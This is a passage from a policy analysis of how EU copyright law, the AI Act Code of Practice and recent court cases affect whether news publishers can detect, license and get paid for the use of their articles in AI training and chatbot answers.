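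The rightsholders' coalition, 40 organisations again including ENPA, still rejected the Code, the summary template and the Commission's accompanying guidelines on 30 July 2025. Its *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's federation, said the Commission had "largely ignored" the coalition's feedback and that the result benefited only AI developers. The coalition asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and called on Parliament and member states to challenge the process. The statement does not discuss individual measures, and its claim about ignored feedback is hard to reconcile with the changes on opt-outs and small firms. Its criticism is easier to defend as a judgement on the whole package, because neither the Code nor the template lets a newspaper establish whether a model was trained on its articles.

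### What the developers wanted

Developers also accused the drafters of departing from copyright law, but in the opposite direction. An unsigned industry paper on the second draft in Germany's lobby register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, criticised "unworkable third-party opt-outs" and unclear checks on datasets. It called for both to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The drafters went further than this on datasets by dropping the checks altogether, but they tightened the opt-out provision, replacing best efforts with a full commitment.

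In March 2025 the technology trade association CCIA Europe told Euronews that the third draft still contained "far-ranging obligations regarding copyright and transparency" and that these would threaten trade secrets. DOT Europe, another trade association, thought the draft somewhat better but still too broad in places. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright problem* (2025), from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright.

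CCIA Europe then said that the copyright section had "worsened" in the final version, objecting to "new disproportionate measures" on complaints, search engines and the development of opt-out mechanisms. All three had appeared in earlier drafts in some form, but the final version added a duty to act on complaints and a firmer commitment to other opt-out protocols. The search-engine provision only encourages companies such as Google to ensure that a publisher's opt-out from AI training does not directly harm the indexing of its pages. Publishers had more reason to complain about that wording than the industry did, since it leaves them relying on a search company's goodwill.

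Most large Western developers signed the code. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the copyright and transparency duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan objected to the Code in general, so it is unclear how much of his objection concerned copyright.

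Google was slightly more specific, warning in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that "departures from EU copyright law" could slow the development of AI in Europe, but it did not identify any. OpenAI described the Code as a practical way to meet EU rules, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A few months earlier, it had asked the US government for a clear copyright exemption for AI companies, as Meyer reported. OpenAI's signature is therefore better evidence that it found the Code tolerable than that it agreed with publishers about copyright.

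### Putting the chapter into practice

The Code's strongest promise on opt-outs depends on work its drafters left unfinished. Robots.txt is the only protocol it names. Signatories must also honour any protocol that an international or European standards body has adopted. They must honour other protocols that are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders, but only after rightsholders and AI providers have generally agreed on them in talks organised by the EU.

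The Commission has started those talks with help from the EU's intellectual property office, according to the legal news site IE-Forum. The AI Office held a workshop on a shortlist of protocols on 2 June 2026. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, pressed there for IPTC metadata, rights information stored inside an image file. That would suit a newspaper's photographs, because the information can stay with a picture when it is copied to other websites. It would do little for articles, because copying a page's text usually leaves any metadata behind.

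A register of opt-outs that recognises works by digital fingerprint might help more, because it could in principle identify an article wherever it appeared, including in a dataset that someone else had compiled. In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the European Commission said it was finishing a study of such a register. It was still examining whether the register was feasible.

Signatories discuss the Code's application in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office went through the duty to publish information about crawlers and opt-outs, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that signatories are expected to notify rightsholders automatically of changes. Neither account mentions any finding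 on which signatories were already doing so.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether signatories are following the copyright chapter. A publisher can check its server logs to see whether a known crawler obeyed robots.txt, and it can look for the crawler information that signatories have promised to publish. But signatories don't have to publish their copyright policies, the number of complaints they receive or how they respond to them. The AI Office can demand this information, including from Meta and other companies that did not sign.

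## Licensing, payment and the review of EU copyright law

Neither the summary template nor the Code of Practice requires developers to pay newspapers. To claim payment under copyright law, a publisher has to show that the developer copied its articles and that the text and data mining exception did not allow the copying. To negotiate a price, the publisher also needs some idea of how much the developer copied.

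ENPA treats disclosure as a step towards payment. News Media Europe's (NME) *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument, saying that publishers without meaningful insight into training data cannot check compliance, enforce their rights or negotiate fair licences. ENPA had already joined NME, EMMA and the European Federation of Journalists in an opinion piece in Delano, *AI must not feed on human creativity without compensation*, which called professional content the "indispensable raw material" of AI. That is a reason to pay the press as a whole, but it does not determine what share a particular newspaper should receive.

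Disclosure would help some publishers much more than others. Suppose a developer reveals that it copied 50,000 freely readable articles from each of two newspapers in 2024, and only one of them had opted out. If the exception covers AI training, the newspaper that opted out has a claim and can use the figure in negotiations. The other learns that the developer used its work lawfully and for free. Opting out now would not entitle it to payment for the articles already copied.

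### Deals without disclosure

Several large European publishers signed licences before developers had any duty to disclose anything about their training data. OpenAI announced a deal with Axel Springer in December 2023, and others with Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa Media in March 2024. All three deals covered both training and the use of articles in ChatGPT's answers. In January 2025 the French developer Mistral made a deal to use Agence France-Presse's stories in its chatbot's answers.

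These companies probably did not need a list of training data because they had other things to sell, such as archives, a steady supply of new reporting and a well-known name. A local paper has less to offer. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) observes that licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, though the think tank is also arguing for its own collective payment scheme. A local paper might learn from an itemised list that a model had been trained on 300 of its articles, but a lawyer could easily cost more than those articles were worth.

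Disclosure also does not give publishers the power to refuse a bad offer. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), a commentary on Google's dispute with a Hungarian publisher, points out that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain. NME wants publishers that reject unfair terms to be protected from retaliation, because publishers depend on large platforms to make their articles easy to find.

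Research can also provide proof without disclosure. NME cites a 2024 Utrecht University study that found press content in ChatGPT's training data, and says that researchers repeated the result in six other countries. It also says that such work is costly and that technical barriers obstruct it. Disclosure would therefore make proof cheaper and more complete, which matters most to publishers that cannot afford their own research.

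Collective licensing would probably help local papers more. A collecting society negotiates one agreement for many publishers, and under "extended" collective licensing the law applies that agreement to publishers that have not joined. NME supports voluntary collective licences, including extended ones, but opposes forcing publishers to license their work. Disclosure would still be useful, because the society would need to know whose articles developers had used in order to divide the money fairly.

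### Parliament's resolution

Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. Voss's draft had rejected the idea that the mining exception was meant for AI training. In the final text, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament only notes "ambiguities" and asks for swift clarification. It calls for an additional legal framework on licensing but also asks for an assessment that does not presuppose new legislation.

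The table sets Parliament's main requests beside the reply that the European Commission gave later in 2026.

| Subject | Parliament's position | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised list | Providers should identify every protected work used for training | Defends the summary template; will explore other ways to inform rightsholders |
| Crawling records | Crawlers should identify themselves, and AI companies should keep detailed records | No specific commitment |
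| Presumption of use | If a provider breaks its transparency duties, the law should presume that it used the work unless it proves otherwise | Will investigate ways to strengthen enforcement |
| Past use | The Commission should look for a way to secure immediate, fair payment | No specific commitment |
| Flat-rate global licence | Opposed | No position |
| Training abroad | EU copyright law should apply to every model on the EU market | No specific commitment |

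The itemised list appears only in the resolution's preamble. In the numbered requests, Parliament asks less specifically for "transparency and source documentation" and an improved template. The preamble says that information about which third-party content a company used is not a trade secret, yet in requesting crawling records, Parliament tells the Commission to take trade secrets into account. The Commission could therefore meet the numbered requests without demanding a list of works. It could also ignore them, since the resolution is non-binding, as NEMO's *European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI* points out.

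The presumption of use would also need new legislation, because it depends on transparency duties that exist only in the resolution. NME prefers a looser test from a French bill, which would presume use from any indication that made it plausible. A chatbot answer that closely followed an article might be enough. NME adds that the presumption would not automatically establish infringement, so a developer could presumably still argue that the mining exception allowed the use.

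Two other requests may matter more to a local paper. Parliament wants providers to pay the reasonable legal costs of rightsholders who win in court, which would make small claims less risky to bring. It also asks the Commission to consider compensation from AI companies that demonstrably divert traffic and revenue from news outlets, with particular attention to local and regional media. A newspaper could support that claim partly with its own visitor figures, without knowing what a model was trained on.

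A flat-rate global licence would let an AI developer pay once and train on everything. The European Parliament rejected the idea because it wants payment to reflect the value of the content and rightsholders to be free to refuse.

ENPA, EMMA and NME welcomed the vote the same day in EMMA's *European Press Publishers welcome adoption of EP report on Copyright and GenAI* (2026). They urged the Commission to quickly turn the main demands into concrete proposals, and asked for full transparency, effective enforcement and a functioning licensing market. They did not single out the itemised list, the presumption or payment for past use. The resolution gave ENPA much of what it wanted, but ENPA's influence on it is hard to judge because few contacts between ENPA and Voss are recorded.

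### What the Italian case decided

On 12 May 2026 the EU Court of Justice ruled on Meta's challenge to a different system for paying publishers (Case C-797/23). Italian law requires online services to negotiate payment for press content and to hand over the data needed to calculate it. During the talks, the services may not make a publisher's articles less visible in search results. If the parties cannot agree, AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, sets the amount.

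In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted such a system on three conditions. The payment must be in return for permission to use the publication, the publisher must be able to refuse permission or give it for free, and a service that does not use the publication must not have to pay. The Italian court has to check whether the national law meets these conditions.

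Part of the Court's reasoning helps ENPA, because it recognised that only the online services have the information needed to value their use of press content, such as the revenue it brings in, and that this weakens publishers in negotiations. But this supports sharing commercial data with a negotiating partner, which is different from publishing a list of training sources. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, clarified the limits on 19 November in an opinion on a similar Belgian law. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) says that publishers should receive only the information necessary to determine payment, and must keep it confidential.

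The Italian judgment concerns publishers' right over the online use of their publications, and it links payment to permission. It does not decide whether AI training needs a licence, because that depends on the text and data mining exception, which was not at issue.

### Like Company v Google

That question is before the EU Court of Justice in Like Company v Google (C-250/25), the Court's first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court asked two questions about training and two about the answers. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December.

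Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. In a heading in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he wrote that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained on the company's articles. He also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. In case the judges disagree, he added that the mining exception generally allows training, which is the opposite of Voss's view. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

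The case illustrates ENPA's argument well, since the training questions may go unanswered partly because evidence is lacking. Better disclosure would have removed that obstacle, but on Szpunar's reading the press publishers' right would still not cover training, and a newspaper would have to rely on the copyright in the articles themselves.

The Advocate General was more favourable to publishers on Gemini's answers. When a user asks a question, the chatbot can search the web, retrieve news articles and use them to write a reply. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether this infringes the publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and on whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording or form, to the point where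 the reader no longer needs the original. Publishers do not own the facts, so Google faces much less legal risk when an answer only reports them.

Publishers can gather much of this evidence themselves by asking the chatbot questions, saving the replies and checking their server logs. The AI Act's training-data summary adds little because it doesn't cover live retrieval. Parliament and NME want transparency duties to cover retrieval as well.

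If the Court follows Szpunar, it will explain when chatbot answers infringe publishers' rights but leave the training question formally open. If it answers all four questions, it could settle whether the mining exception covers AI training at all. A ruling that the exception does not would greatly strengthen publishers' claims for past use, but they would still have to prove copying and agree a price.

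### The Commission's review

The European Commission is reviewing the 2019 Copyright Directive and preparing possible new measures. It opened a call for evidence in May 2026, announced in its *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026), and accepted responses until 25 June. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* treats the call as formal confirmation that legislation is coming.

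A more detailed consultation followed on 29 September. *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. It closed on 3 November, the day of Szpunar's opinion, so most respondents must have answered without knowing what he would advise. The Commission has not yet published a proposal, but Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of creators' organisations, expects one in the first quarter of 2027. Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, which took more than two and a half years for the 2019 directive.

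Searches found no ENPA submission to either exercise. NME's response to the call for evidence is the closest guide to ENPA's position, though the two associations may disagree on some points. Where possible, NME prefers targeted new laws to reopening the 2019 directive. It gave no reason, but reopening the directive would give technology companies a chance to seek changes to the press publishers' right.

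### The case against new licensing duties

Technology associations want to keep the mining exception. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, told the Commission that the current framework could, given time, balance the interests of creators and developers. It asked the Commission to finish gathering evidence before deciding whether to legislate. Waiting is reasonable while the Court is considering the exception, but delay hurts publishers more than developers, who can keep using material from publishers that have not opted out.

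CCIA, another technology association, is worried about changes to the opt-out system. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), written for CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, warns that mandatory but ineffective opt-out tools could make AI development significantly harder and more expensive. The article favours international standards instead.

The cost argument is strongest against individual licences for the whole web. FineWeb, the web-text collection that Hugging Face examined, draws on 4 million domains. If a contract for each domain cost €1,000 to negotiate (an invented figure), negotiations alone would cost €4 billion. Licensing the press is a much smaller problem because many publishers already belong to national associations, so a few dozen collective agreements might cover a large share of European news.

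Licensing could also favour the richest developers. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in Like Company could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by non-European multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or receive a fair share. Mistral, a European developer with an interest in avoiding that outcome, has called for a content levy, as Open Future notes. If paying the levy gave developers the right to train on everything, the levy would closely resemble the flat-rate licence that Parliament opposes.

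Training outside the EU is harder to deal with because copyright is territorial. A developer that copies articles in the United States can argue that EU law does not govern the copying. A licensing duty that applied only to training in Europe might therefore drive developers away without earning publishers much. Parliament wants to keep models off the EU market if their training did not comply with EU copyright law, wherever it took place. This would remove the incentive to move, but regulators would need reliable information about training in other countries, which the present summaries do not provide.

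### Where governments stand

Pressure from member states has grown during 2026. On 12 May, culture ministers discussed the Copyright Directive and AI at the request of Germany, Austria, Spain, Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reports that by 17 November, Germany and 10 other countries were urging the Commission to propose new legislation. Eleven governments are not enough to pass a law in the Council, which normally needs at least 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population. The eleven may also disagree about what the law should say.

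Germany has since proposed a more specific plan, according to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. It would base payment on AI output that competes directly with human work. Rightsholders that allowed unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those that opted out would negotiate their own licences. The plan leaves open how to calculate the fees and what counts as direct competition. If the plan works as Mills describes, a local paper could receive royalties without proving that a developer had trained on its articles, but it would have to give up control over their use in training.
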